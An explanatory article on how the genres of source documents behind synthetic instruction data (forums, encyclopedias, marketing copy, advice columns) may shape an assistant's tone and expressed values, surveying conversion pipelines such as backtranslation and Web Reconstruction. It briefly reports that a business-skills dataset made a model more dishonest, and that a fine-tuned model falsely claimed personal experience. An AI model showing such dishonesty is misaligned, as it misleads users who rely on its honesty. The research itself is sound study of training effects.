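# How the source genres behind synthetic instruction data shape an assistant's persona and values

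## What are source genres, synthetic instruction data and an assistant's persona?

An AI assistant is a language model that developers have trained to answer requests. Part of that training uses instruction data, which are pairs of a request and a response. People write some of these pairs by hand. Developers produce many others synthetically, often by having a language model turn existing documents, such as forum threads, encyclopedia articles, marketing copy or advice columns, into questions and answers. Forum posters and advertisers take different attitudes towards their readers and their own claims, and some of that difference may pass into the instruction data and from there into the assistant.

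### From base model to assistant

An assistant starts as a base model, a network that has learned only to predict text. The network takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the network to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the original text. A base model that receives the question "Should I refinance my mortgage?" may continue with an answer, a second question or the rest of a forum thread, since all of these follow such questions on the web.

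Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) narrows this down. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an SFT dataset as a collection of prompts x and responses y. For each pair, training raises the probability of y given x, token by token. The model therefore learns a response's wording in the same way as its content. It learns to predict the word "probably" just as it learns to predict an interest rate, and if most responses about loans open with a caution, it learns to open with one.

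Preference optimisation usually comes next. The data contain two or more responses to the same request and a judgement about which is better, and training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the others. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of how training changes the fiction that models write, follows one model family through four checkpoints: the base model, SFT, a widely used form of preference optimisation called DPO, and a final round of reinforcement learning. In a sequence like this, the model goes through further training after SFT and before it reaches users, and that training can weaken or strengthen whatever the model learned from the SFT data.

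*The Assistant Axis* (2026) examined a direction in a network's internal activity that corresponds to its default assistant character. The researchers took this direction from two finished assistants and pushed the matching base models along it while those models completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions tended to be written from the perspective of helpful kinds of people. This suggests that SFT on instruction data largely selects and modifies characters that the base model can already produce.

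### Why developers make instruction data synthetically

Hand-written responses are slow and expensive to collect, and most existing documents are not written as a request and a reply. Suitable examples are scarcest in specialised subjects and in languages with little text online. *Soro* (2026), which describes a chatbot for Tajik, gives a typical solution. The developers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 40,000 examples from passages in school textbooks, Wikipedia and other reference material. They specified a "teacher-like" manner, with accessible language, metaphors and frequent follow-up questions. Native speakers then reviewed every example against four criteria, including consistency with that tone.

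Gemini was the rewriting model here, meaning the language model that writes or edits requests and responses during conversion. (Researchers also call it a teacher when another model learns from its outputs.) Conversion is any procedure that turns a document into instruction data, and procedures vary widely in how much of the original wording they keep. The Tajik pipeline set its own voice and took mainly content from the documents. *HSS-Synth* (2026), a method for the humanities and social sciences, focuses much more on the original author. Its rewriting model writes the instruction that an existing document would answer, and also describes the author's likely stance, mindset and emotional tone as a role for the writer to adopt. That design partly aims for carry-over, meaning that a feature of the source persists in the converted data or in the trained model.

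### Genre, register, style and topic

A source genre is the kind of document that a training example came from, defined by its venue and purpose, such as a discussion forum where people compare experiences or a company page meant to sell something. A register is the pattern of language typical of a situation, such as the hedged, first-person talk of a forum. Style is narrower and refers to the habits of a particular writer or publication, such as a columnist's habit of always opening with a joke. Topic is what the text is about.

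Much research on web text uses "genre" and "register" interchangeably. Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (*Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, 2024) trace "genre" to discourse analysis and "register" to corpus linguistics, the study of language through large collections of text. They add that the distinction has mattered little for automatic classification. It matters more when a model rewrites source text into instruction data, because the model can replace the language of a forum while the example still comes from a forum.

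These four invented answers to the question "Should I refinance my mortgage?" all rest on the same fact, that refinancing pays only if the savings exceed the fees.

- Forum user: "I did it last year and it'll probably take me three years to earn back the fees, so maybe run your own numbers first."
- Encyclopedia: "Refinancing replaces an existing mortgage with a new loan, and lowers the borrower's total cost when the interest saved exceeds the fees."
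- Lender's web page: "Lock in a lower rate today and watch your savings overtake the closing costs!"
- Advice columnist: "If you expect to move before the savings have repaid the fees, you should leave your loan alone."

The examples share a topic but differ in almost everything else. The forum user offers personal experience as evidence and uses hedges, words that weaken a claim ("probably", "maybe"). The encyclopedia sentence has no "I" or "you" and makes no recommendation, so it doesn't answer the "should" in the question. The lender's sentence assumes the reader will benefit. The columnist gives a direct instruction with a condition.

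These are differences of stance, the position a text takes towards its subject, its reader or its own claims. Some are easier to edit out than others. A rewriting model could delete the lender's exclamation mark and the word "today" but still produce a calm, well-organised answer that assumes refinancing is a good idea.

### Two ways of sorting web text

One scheme for labeling a dataset's source genres comes from the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE). Henriksson and colleagues use a simplified version with 25 labels, made up of nine main registers and 16 subregisters. The main registers are narrative, informational description, opinion, interactive discussion, how-to or instructions, informational persuasion, spoken, lyrical and machine-translated text. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) describes nine main registers divided into 25 subregisters,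 but the published list reaches 25 only when it includes the main registers.

A document can carry several CORE labels, which is necessary in practice because hybrids make up as much as a quarter of web documents, by one estimate that Henriksson and colleagues cite. One of their examples is a Swedish page that begins with the writer's breakfast before a berry-picking trip and ends as a standard recipe. Their best classifier reached an average F1 score (a combined measure of missed and mistaken labels) of 79% across languages, and over 90% once they removed documents with uncertain labels. They conclude that much of the remaining error reflects real ambiguity in web text.

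The share of each register also depends on how researchers gather the pages. *Beyond the English Web* (Repo, Skantsi and colleagues, 2021) reports that informational persuasion, the class that contains sales pages, makes up under 3% of the English corpus but 24% of the French one. The English texts came from Google searches and the French from a general web crawl, which picks up more commercial pages. A developer who relied on the English figure could badly underestimate how much marketing copy crawled data contains.

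The other scheme is WebOrganizer, which Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, designed for sorting the text on which base models train. It gives each page one of 24 topics and, separately, one of 24 formats, where format covers style, intent and venue and so comes close to source genre as defined above. To check that the two sets of labels capture different things, they calculated the normalised mutual information between topic T and format F:

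NMI = 2I(T;F) / (H(T) + H(F))

I(T;F) is the amount by which knowing a page's topic reduces uncertainty about its format, and H is the uncertainty in each set of labels on its own. A value of 0 means topic and format are independent, and 1 means each fully determines the other. The result was about 0.10. Some topics and formats go together, such as software development and documentation, but for the most part a page on any topic can appear in any format.

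Wettig and colleagues also grouped pages automatically by the similarity of their contents, and the clusters matched topic far better (0.46) than format (0.13). A team that balances its data with such clusters will therefore mostly balance topics, and may never examine the mix of genres. Quality filters change that mix. In the same study, a popular filter for educational value raised the share of encyclopedia-like "knowledge articles" from 3.6% to 15.2% and cut product pages from 11.5% to 4.1%.

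The four mortgage answers would fall into the two schemes roughly as follows. All four have the same WebOrganizer topic label, Finance & Business.

| Source genre | CORE label | WebOrganizer format |
|---|---|---|
| Forum thread | Interactive discussion | Comment Section or Q&A Forum |
| Encyclopedia article | Encyclopedia article, under informational description | Knowledge Article |
| Lender's web page | Description with intent to sell, under informational persuasion | Product Page |
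| Advice column | Advice, under opinion | No exact match; Nonfiction Writing is the nearest |

CORE is the better guide to language, because it grew out of the same research tradition as Douglas Biber's method of scoring texts by grammatical features that occur together. But it has no separate label for topic, and Repo and colleagues note earlier findings that some of its registers, including many blogs, are recognisable largely by vocabulary that reflects their subject. WebOrganizer is more useful for varying genre while keeping topic fixed. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) includes WebOrganizer's format labels in its annotations for 23.6 billion web documents.

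### Persona and expressed values

A persona is the consistent character that a model shows when it answers as the assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more exactly as the set of traits, values and style that persists across one speaker's documents. Someone with a single persona may still write formally at work and casually to friends, because persona and situation together predict behaviour. An assistant's tone can likewise vary between conversations without a change of persona.

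Expressed values are the priorities visible in a model's answers to questions that call for judgement. The term describes only the answers, whether or not the model believes or wants anything. To measure such a pattern, Ye and colleagues define a behaviour by a written rubric and a set of prompts, most of which do not mention the behaviour. A second model scores each answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 according to how clearly it shows the behaviour, and the average is the tested model's score. They count a dataset as producing the behaviour only if the score after training on it is above the 95% confidence interval for the score before training.

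The same procedure would work for a value that the mortgage answers reveal, such as putting the borrower's interest ahead of the sale. The prompts might ask about loans, used cars and phone contracts, and the rubric would give credit for mentioning costs and for advising against a purchase when the facts warrant it. Counting exclamation marks or hedges in the same answers would measure tone. Either measure could change without the other, so a study that reports only one doesn't show whether the other changed.

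### The question in three parts

Whether source genres shape an assistant depends on a chain of three steps, and evidence for one step does not establish the next.

1. Does a genre's language survive conversion? Rewriting may strip out much of it. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of language models revising personal stories, the stories from Reddit lost more of their markers of personal voice than the more formal recollections did.
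2. Does what survives reach the trained model? Forum-derived examples may be a small part of a large mixture, and preference optimisation may later favour a different manner of answering.
3. Does it change values as well as tone? A model trained on converted sales pages might pick up their enthusiasm and still give sound advice about debt. It might also lose the enthusiasm and keep the habit of recommending a purchase.

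The last possibility deserves serious attention because ordinary-looking data have had unexpected effects before. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7 and that turned out to make the model more dishonest. That case shows that the risk is real, though it does not establish that genre was the cause.

A direct test would convert documents from several genres into instruction data, hold the topics and the rewriting model fixed, train copies of one base model on the results, and compare the values the copies express. As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment, though several studies come near it. Myntti and colleagues trained models on separate registers but compared their scores on knowledge and reasoning tests rather than their values. *PersonaFactory* (2026) kept the users' messages identical and regenerated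 the assistant's replies in three ways before fine-tuning, but it varied the instructions to the model that wrote the replies, not the source documents. In *The Moltbook Files* (2026), Brach, Beltoft and colleagues found that training on posts from Reddit and from a forum for AI agents lowered a model's truthfulness by similar amounts, but they did not match the topics of the two sets.

The closest study is probably *Experiences Build Characters*, by Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026). They continued training one base model, Llama-3-8B, on 11 combinations of text, including court opinions, classic literature and technical forums, using the same amount of text from each source. The resulting models scored differently on a personality questionnaire. But court opinions and technical forums differ in topic as well as register, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. The training texts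 were also raw documents, and the study therefore does not test the effect of converting documents into instruction data.

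## How are documents turned into instruction data, and what survives?

Conversion procedures differ mainly in who writes the response. In some, the response is text that a person posted or published, perhaps with small edits. In others, a language model writes the response, taking only facts or raw material from the document.

A small invented example makes the differences visible. A tenant starts a forum thread with the title "Landlord keeping $300 of my deposit for repainting. Worth fighting?", and the top reply is:

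> Had this two years ago. I'm no lawyer, but normal wear and tear is usually on them, so I'd probably ask for an itemised list first. Mine backed down the same day. Honestly, most landlords are just hoping you won't ask lol

The reply contains a legal fact, a piece of advice, an anecdote, several hedges and a negative view of landlords. The conversion method determines how much of this reaches the training data.

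### Selecting and lightly editing human answers

The lightest conversion is to pick good answers and tidy them up. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a large base model on only 1,000 examples in *LIMA* (2023), 750 of which came from Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), wikiHow and Reddit. They wanted varied requests but responses that all resembled those of one helpful AI assistant, and each site needed different rules for picking and tidying answers.

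- **Stack Exchange** supplied 400 examples. The researchers took the top answer to a question if its score was at least 10. Automatic filters then removed answers under 1,200 or over 4,096 characters, answers that referred to other answers, and answers in the first person ("I", "my"). Code blocks and lists stayed, while links and images went.
- **wikiHow** supplied 200. The article's title became the request and its body became the response. The researchers changed the usual opening, "This article...", to "The following answer..." and cut some sections.
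- **Reddit** supplied 150, all of them creative writing that the researchers picked by hand. They distrusted Reddit's votes as a guide because jokes and sarcasm often beat serious answers. They also took 70 questions from a general discussion forum, but used them only for testing and left the answers out.

The tenant's reply would fail the Stack Exchange rules because it is short and in the first person. A longer, impersonal answer with the same low opinion of landlords would pass, because the rules don't cover opinions.

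Zhou and colleagues tested the filters by training two smaller models, one on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples and the other on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the first model's answers about half a point higher for helpfulness on a six-point scale. The filters for length, votes and first-person language were tested together, so the result doesn't show how much the first-person filter contributed.

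The LIMA model could still produce forum-like claims of experience. In one test prompt, a user wanted to drug a neighbour's barking dog, and the model's answer began, "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before." The model may have learned this from forum posts in its pretraining data. The first-person filter applied only to Stack Exchange, so it could also have come from the Reddit fiction or the researchers' own answers.

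### Keeping the document and writing an instruction for it

In 2023, two groups avoided hand selection by keeping each document as the response and having a language model write a request that the document would answer. Researchers call this instruction backtranslation or reverse instructions.

*LongForm* (Köksal, Schick and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to write instructions for 10,000 web pages and 5,000 Wikipedia extracts. The instructions came in three styles: formal instructions, informal chatbot messages and search queries. One of the web texts begins "I do love pizza rolls", recommends mixing them into macaroni and cheese, and jokes that the author will probably die before 30. For this text, GPT-3 wrote the instruction "Describe your favorite snack food." The pair therefore trains a model to answer a question about its own tastes by describing those of the person who wrote the web text.

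The same thing can happen to the tenant thread if a model writes the instruction "My landlord wants to keep $300 of my deposit for repainting. Have you ever dealt with this?" and the forum reply is used word for word as the response. A model trained on this pair learns the fact about wear and tear, but it also learns to claim a past tenancy and to assume that landlords act in bad faith, because the new instruction makes all of that look like a suitable answer.

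Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, added a selection step. Their procedure had five stages:

1. They took 502,133 passages from web pages, each the text under a heading.
2. They trained a model on 3,200 human-written pairs in reverse, so that it predicted the instruction from the response.
3. That model wrote an instruction for every passage.
4. A second model, which they had trained on the same pairs in the usual direction, scored each passage from 1 to 5 as an example of how an AI assistant should answer.
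5. They trained a better model on the highest-scoring pairs, used it to score everything again, and kept 41,821 pairs.

Selection was essential. Training on the pairs without it did not improve the model's ability to follow instructions, however many pairs the researchers added.

Marketing copy can go through the instruction-writing stage as easily as a forum post. In one example, a passage promoting a company that coaches people with disabilities includes a sentence that begins "We recommend an 8 or 12 Session program". The generated instruction is written as if by the company's owner, who asks what to put in materials for parents. The sales text is unchanged but now serves as an assistant's advice to a client.

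Li and colleagues expected web text and assistant text to differ, so they added a sentence to each training example to help the model tell them apart. The human-written pairs got "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant" and the converted ones got "Answer with knowledge from web search". When they tested the trained model on 30 sensitive prompts, the "AI Assistant" sentence tended to produce safer answers. This suggests that the model had linked the two sources to different behaviour, although the words "AI Assistant" might encourage caution on their own.

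### Extracting question-and-answer pairs

Some web pages already contain a question and its answer, among advertisements, menus and other clutter. In *MAmmoTH2*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, WebInstruct, from such pages. They trained a classifier on 100,000 problems from quiz sites and used it to find similar pages in a web crawl. They then used a language model to extract question-and-answer pairs from 18 million documents. Only 30% of the documents had any, and these produced about 5 million pairs.

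Two language models then refined the pairs. They removed unrelated content, fixed formatting and formality, and added explanations where an answer had none. This last stage rewrites a good deal. From the tenant thread, extraction would give the title as the question and the reply as the answer. Refinement might change the question to "Can a landlord deduct the cost of repainting from a security deposit?" and the answer to:

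> A landlord usually cannot charge a tenant for normal wear and tear, which often includes faded or lightly marked paint. The tenant should first ask for an itemised list of deductions. Landlords often withdraw such charges when a tenant objects, because they rely on tenants not asking.

The instruction version omits the slang and the writer's admission that they are not a lawyer. It also generalizes from one landlord who backed down to landlords as a group. The cynical opinion remains, but it sounds more authoritative because the reader can no longer see that it rests on one person's experience. The explanation about faded paint is new.

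Similarly, a published example from WebInstruct uses a quiz question that asks which of four remarks is not biased language. The answer key gives "I think I've been gypped", although "gypped" derives from "Gypsy". The refining model kept the quiz author's judgement and added a justification that was not in the source, namely that the expression may offend but does not directly target a group. Yue and colleagues present the pair as a successful refinement.

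Human reviewers checked 50 refined examples and found that 78% had improved, while 10% contained newly invented content. They judged correctness, format and explanations, so we can learn little from their results about changes of stance.

Yue and colleagues also trained one base model separately on pairs from forums and pairs from education sites. The model trained on education data scored higher on four of five reasoning tests, including 58.0% against 51.0% on school mathematics problems, and the model trained on forum data scored slightly higher on the fifth. Few studies compare source genres within a single pipeline. But the researchers measured only reasoning and did not match the two sets for topic.

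### Rewriting the response

In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) combined backtranslation with rewriting. They generated an instruction for each web document, then asked Llama-2-70B-chat, an existing assistant, to improve the document as a response to that instruction. Their prompt told the model to copy text where possible, avoid adding facts, and write a direct answer that read "as if written by an AI Assistant".

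One of their examples starts from an article about San Jose's unpopular light railway. Most of the article is critical figures, such as the share of county residents who use the line (less than 1%), but the writer also recalls riding the trains in 1990 and finding it "weird at best" that they ran so slowly among pedestrians. The rewritten answer replaces this first-person recollection with a general claim and adds a hedge: slow trains "may not appeal to commuters".

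The rewritten answer keeps the article's critical stance. It opens with low ridership, high costs and poor performance, and later faults the technology industry for neglecting public transport. When the researchers asked the same Llama model the question without the article, it listed eight possible reasons that would fit almost any city. The sharper criticism therefore probably came from the article.

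By contrast, the promotional tone of a press release grew during conversion. The original is one fairly restrained sentence about Apple completing its purchase of the music app Shazam. The rewritten version uses the word "thrilled", calls the deal a milestone, and adds enthusiastic quotations from two executives. The version the model wrote without the source has a similar tone. The tone probably grew because the rewriting model had already learned to associate it strongly with press releases.

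Nguyen and colleagues measured the overall effect with MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. Two samples of the Llama model's own answers scored 0.960 against each other. Compared with the model's answers, the original web texts scored 0.034 and the rewritten texts 0.340. Rewriting therefore moved the documents part of the way towards the model's usual prose but left a large gap. The researchers did not report a score between the rewritten texts and the originals, which would show more directly how much of the source remained.

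### Using the document to correct or request an answer

Web Reconstruction keeps the least of the original wording. In *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 70% of their documents from the general web, 15% from mathematical pages and 15% from code. They produced 100,000 examples by two methods, in a 2:1 ratio.

Before either, a language model reads the document and describes its author in at most 30 words. For the tenant thread, it might write "a renter who has been through a deposit dispute and gives blunt, practical advice". Later prompts instruct the model to write a request that fits this profile. The author's character therefore shapes the user's request, whereas in *HSS-Synth* it shapes the response.

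The more common method, which the researchers call Web as Instruction, turns the document into material for a rewriting task. The model writes a request such as "Condense the advice in this thread into a short, formal notice for a tenants' newsletter", and the thread follows in full. A model then carries out the request:

> Tenants who face deductions for repainting should request an itemised list of charges. Normal wear and tear is usually the landlord's responsibility. One tenant reports that a landlord withdrew the charge on the same day.

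The forum language is still in the training example, but as part of the request. SFT trains the model to produce the response, so the model learns to answer forum language in a different style. If the request were different, such as one for a livelier version of the thread, the response could keep much more of the original style.

The other method, Web as Response, begins like backtranslation. The model writes a request that the document would answer, perhaps "My landlord wants $300 of my deposit for repainting. What should I do, step by step?" It then drafts an answer without looking at the document:

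> 1. Check your lease for terms about painting.
> 2. Gather photos from the days you moved in and out.
> 3. Contact your landlord politely to discuss the charge.

In the last step, the model receives the document along with the draft and improves the answer:

> 1. Check your lease for any terms about painting.
> 2. Ask your landlord for an itemised list of deductions. Normal wear and tear is usually the landlord's responsibility.
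> 3. Gather photographs from the day you moved in and the day you left.
> 4. If you disagree with the charge, explain why in writing.

The thread contributed a fact and a piece of advice, and the model chose the layout and tone. The remark about landlords didn't fit anywhere in the draft and is easy to leave out. Most of the character of such an answer comes from the rewriting model.

Llama-3-8B averaged 28.17 on instruction-following benchmarks when fine-tuned on 100,000 examples from Web Reconstruction, and 13.65 when fine-tuned on 100,000 from plain backtranslation. The same 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced both datasets from the same source pages. The benchmarks test, for example, whether an answer obeys a word limit or whether a judge model prefers it to another system's answer. They do not measure character, so the scores don't show whether the two fine-tuned models differed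 in their values.

A further test suggests that these benchmarks depend little on the document. With a different rewriting model, Jiang and colleagues skipped the correction step and used the first drafts as final answers. The average instruction-following score fell only from 28.41 to 27.92, though the change affected only a third of the examples, which probably made the drop smaller.

### What each conversion can preserve

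The table summarises what can reach the response or, for questions, the request. It ignores quality filters. The entries are judgements based on each procedure and its published examples, not measured rates.

| Feature | Light editing | New instruction, same text | Extraction and refinement | Rewriting | Web Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Yes | Yes | Yes, with additions | Mostly, with additions | Some |
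| Choice of questions | Yes | Only as a guess from the text | Yes, with new wording | Only as a guess from the text | Only as a guess from the text and author profile |
| Opinion | Yes | Yes | Often, as a general claim | Often, without the "I" | Sometimes |
| Hedges | Yes, except first-person ones under LIMA's rules | Yes | Partly | Partly | Rarely |
| Form of address | Mostly | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Only if the request calls for it |
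| Layout | Mostly | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Only if the request calls for it |

In refined and rewritten data, opinion often survives while form of address rarely does, so a search for "I" or slang could miss it.

### Why quality filters select among registers

Quality filters often reject examples partly for how they are written. Li and colleagues told their scoring model to give the lowest mark to answers that draw on another person's experience, look like a forum post or contain promotional text. A complete and helpful answer could still get only 3 out of 5 if it read like a blog, and the final dataset required at least 4.5. These rules would exclude the tenant's reply even if its advice were right. An earlier step also dropped passages whose headings contained words such as "forum" or "advertisement".

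Filters can have the same effect even when register isn't one of their criteria. WebInstruct's classifier was trained on quiz sites, and 87% of the resulting pairs were exam-style, while the other 13% came from forums. Köksal and colleagues chose only web pages with at least three upvotes on Reddit, which favours whatever Reddit users like to share. They worried that news might dominate, so they picked one page from each of 10,000 clusters to add variety. Wettig and colleagues found that such clusters mostly follow topic, so this probably broadened the subjects more than the genres.

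Selection also changes what a genre label means. The Stack Exchange answers that pass LIMA's rules are long, impersonal and self-contained, which makes them among the least forum-like answers on the site. A dataset could therefore take a large share of its text from forums and still contain very little writing in a forum style.

These filters still let through low-quality pairs. Li and colleagues had an expert label 250 pairs as high or low quality and compared the labels with their scoring model's choices. Of the pairs the model accepted in the second round, the expert had labeled only 52% as high quality. Some personal and promotional text may well have passed the filters, though the researchers did not count it.

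Rewriting weakens the case for filtering. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, a small model trained on rewritten but unfiltered documents beat a standard reference model in 73.4% of comparisons, compared with 71.7% for filtering without rewriting and 74.4% for both. A team that wants as much data as possible might reasonably skip the filter. It would then include many forum posts and sales pages that the filter would have rejected, and rely on the rewriting model to fix their language. The San Jose example suggests that a source's opinions can survive rewriting.

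### Conversions in pipelines from 2025 and 2026

Open pipelines use different approaches. In Web Reconstruction and the Tajik *Soro* project, a model writes the answers, whereas *HSS-Synth* builds on the idea behind backtranslation. These projects are too few to establish what most developers do, but they show that light and heavy conversions are both still in use.

The largest of the recent examples, *FineInstructions*, has more than a billion question-and-answer pairs and stays close to the original text. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) collected real queries from chatbot logs, search engines, forums and other sources, and turned them into about 18 million templates with blanks for specific details. A search system matches each document to templates it could answer. A small language model then fills in the blanks and marks the passages that answer the question, and a program copies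 those passages into the response.

At least 80% of each answer must be text from the document, though the model may rephrase slightly or add a few words at the start. For the tenant thread, a template such as "Can my landlord charge me for [type of damage]?" could come from a stranger's search query, while nearly all of the answer would be the forum user's own words. The answer can keep that user's hedges, opinions and anecdotes, even though the forum no longer determines which question the model learns to answer.

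Patel and colleagues also train models from scratch on these pairs instead of ordinary documents. Nemotron-CC, a 2024 pretraining dataset that they use for comparison, also includes question-and-answer pairs, along with rephrased documents and lists of key facts. In pipelines like these, a model can pick up a source's register from converted data well before SFT begins.

FineInstructions uses a judge model to score each pair from 1 to 5 and keeps those that score at least 4. The top score goes to answers that address the query without vague, repetitive or irrelevant content. The paper describes no penalty for sounding like a forum or an advertisement, so the tenant's reply could pass, although Li and colleagues' rules would exclude it.

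## What attitudes and norms do forums, encyclopedias, marketing copy and advice columns carry?

Every genre has expectations about what a writer owes the reader, such as whether to mention a product's drawbacks or take a side in a dispute. Wikipedia's editors and advertising regulators have written some of these down, while others appear only in the genre's typical language. Opinions can survive a rewrite that changes their wording, as in the San Jose example, so these expectations might too.

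### Forums

The typical forum answer comes from a stranger who once had a similar problem, tells a short first-person story about it, and offers the outcome as evidence, as in the tenant's reply about the landlord who backed down. Register classifiers detect some of this storytelling. One that Repo and colleagues trained on Swedish pages labeled 27% of the discussion pages as narrative. The French figure was only 3%, though, and the researchers attribute the poor Swedish result mostly to a shortage of discussion pages in the training data.

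Forum users often express uncertainty by disclaiming expertise ("I'm no lawyer"). Readers can also see uncertainty in the disagreement between replies. If five people answer the tenant and two of them think $300 isn't worth a fight, the question is clearly open, even if all five sound sure. A pipeline that keeps only the top reply loses that disagreement and trains the model on one confident answer.

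Reddit's etiquette guide asks people to vote for posts that contribute to the conversation, whether or not they agree with them. Stack Exchange warns new answerers against statements based on opinion, and asks them to support any they make with references or personal experience. Both sites rank answers by votes, so in practice a good answer is one that other users like. Voting may reward accuracy on a programming site and wit elsewhere, which is why the LIMA researchers distrusted Reddit's votes.

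Some researchers also associate forums with hostility. *Follow the Norm* (2026), a study of the reasons models give for moral judgements, includes a prompt for generating rules that reflect a "cynical view of Reddit norms". In this view, users expect hostile readers and justify their behaviour as self-protection. The cynicism came from the prompt, so the rules are not evidence of how Reddit users behave. But a model trained on synthetic forum text of this kind learns someone's idea of a forum, which may be harsher than the real one.

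The amount of forum text in a base model's training data depends heavily on the quality filter. In the web crawl that Wettig and colleagues labeled, comment sections and discussion boards made up 8.3% of the text. A filter for educational value cut this to 4.4%. Another popular filter, which selects text similar to a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations, raised it from 8.3% to 12.4%, and raised the share of question-and-answer forums from 0.8% to 2.6%. The reference set also included answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, which probably accounts for part of the increase.

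### Encyclopedias

Encyclopedia articles are among the easiest web texts to recognise. Repo and colleagues trained a classifier only on English, and it correctly identified 83% of informational pages in Finnish, 77% in French and 90% in Swedish. They think this is probably because the informational class includes encyclopedia articles, which are very similar across languages. These articles describe their subject in the third person, and Wikipedia's style manual discourages "I", "we" and "you".

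Wikipedia's neutrality policy asks editors to represent all significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. Editors are expected to:

- state uncontested facts directly, without attributing them to anyone;
- attribute opinions to the people who hold them;
- describe a dispute without taking part in it;
- give a minority view less space than the majority view, and leave out a view that almost nobody holds.

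A companion guideline lists words to watch, including praise without evidence ("legendary", "world-class"), vague attribution ("some people say") and comments from the writer ("notably", "of course"). It also covers reporting verbs, because "claimed" casts doubt on a statement while "revealed" implies that it is true.

An editor who follows these rules handles uncertainty by reporting who disagrees with whom, and rarely adds a "perhaps" of their own. An article on the tenant's problem might state that many jurisdictions bar landlords from charging for normal wear and tear, but it wouldn't advise the tenant on what to do next, because Wikipedia's policies also exclude how-to guides.

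This kind of neutrality is itself a norm. It requires editors to defer to published sources even when those sources contradict their own experience, so subjects that publishers have neglected get less coverage.

Articles also fall short of the policy. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) compared 3,918 pairs of articles on US politics from Wikipedia and Encyclopædia Britannica. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards Democratic views. The gap was smaller for heavily revised articles, and it nearly vanished when measured per word, because Wikipedia's articles are longer.

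Encyclopedia text can also carry bias that is hard to see. Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky (2013), in *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, studied edits that Wikipedia's editors had made to remove bias. Some of the deleted words were openly one-sided, but others only presupposed that a claim was true or subtly cast doubt on it. People who saw the original sentences often failed to find the biased word. A model could learn this bias from encyclopedia text and reproduce it in a voice that users take to be neutral.

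### Marketing copy

In marketing copy, companies address the reader as a possible customer, and the copy succeeds if the reader buys. It often uses imperatives, "you" and praise. Geoffrey Leech's *English in Advertising* (1966), which dealt mainly with British television, found that "new" was the most common adjective, followed by "good" (with "better" and "best").

Product pages make up 11.5% of Wettig and colleagues' crawl, but sales language also appears in press releases and other organisational news (3.4%), spam and short advertisements (2.2%), and organisations' "about" pages (1.7%). Together these categories make up nearly a fifth of the text, although some of it comes from universities, charities and government agencies that aren't selling anything.

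Much marketing copy looks like plain information. In the instructions for their labeling model, Wettig and colleagues warned that an "about" page can resemble an encyclopedia article, even though it is unverified and may be self-promotional. Repo and colleagues' English-trained classifier labeled 53% of Finnish persuasion pages, 48% of French ones and 39% of Swedish ones as informational description. Classifiers trained on each language made this mistake on only 13%, 6% and 4% of the pages, so better training data fixes most of the problem. A developer who uses a poorly matched classifier, or who tries to detect marketing copy by searching for exclamation marks, could still let a lot of it through as neutral text.

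Marketers seldom express doubt about a product, and qualifications usually appear in small print ("results may vary"). Regulators limit what marketers can leave out. The US Federal Trade Commission requires claims to be truthful and backed by evidence, and Britain's advertising code also forbids misleading customers by omitting material information. But a seller generally has no duty to volunteer that a rival's product is better, or that the customer could manage without one. A page can therefore be poor advice even if every sentence on it is accurate. The lender in the mortgage example mentioned the closing costs, but only to say that the borrower's savings would soon exceed them.

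### Advice columns and r/AmItheAsshole

Advice is much harder to recognise by its language than encyclopedia articles are, and Repo and colleagues note that classifiers score far lower on it. In *Register Variation Online*, Douglas Biber and Jesse Egbert's book on the searchable web, advice shares a chapter with opinion and persuasion, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online's contents list. The norms of advice lie mostly in the structure of the exchange, in which someone describes a personal problem and someone with no stake in it replies with a judgement and an instruction.

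In Dear Abby, an American newspaper column that began in 1956, readers write in about family, friends and etiquette. A single columnist chooses which letters to print and has the last word. "Should" and direct commands suit this arrangement, because the letter writer has asked to be told what to do.

On r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict, commenters take the columnist's place. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) lists the forum's five standard responses: the poster is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the commenter needs more information. The forum's rules require posters to accept the judgement they receive, and after 18 hours a bot labels the post with the top comment's verdict. This system directs attention to blame, whereas a mediator might ask how the two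 sides could settle. But two of the five responses let a commenter avoid blaming anyone.

Commenters hear only the poster's side. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the wider population. The commenters may be too, although a forum about personal conflicts may attract a different mix.

Language models' verdicts on forum posts depend partly on how the poster tells the story. van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 and had one model rewrite them, either changing only trivial details or retelling the events in the first or third person without the forum's jargon. Four other models then judged every version. The trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as changed when the models were simply run again, while the retellings changed 24.3%. Two reviewers checked a sample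 of 100 rewrites and agreed that all preserved the core conflict.

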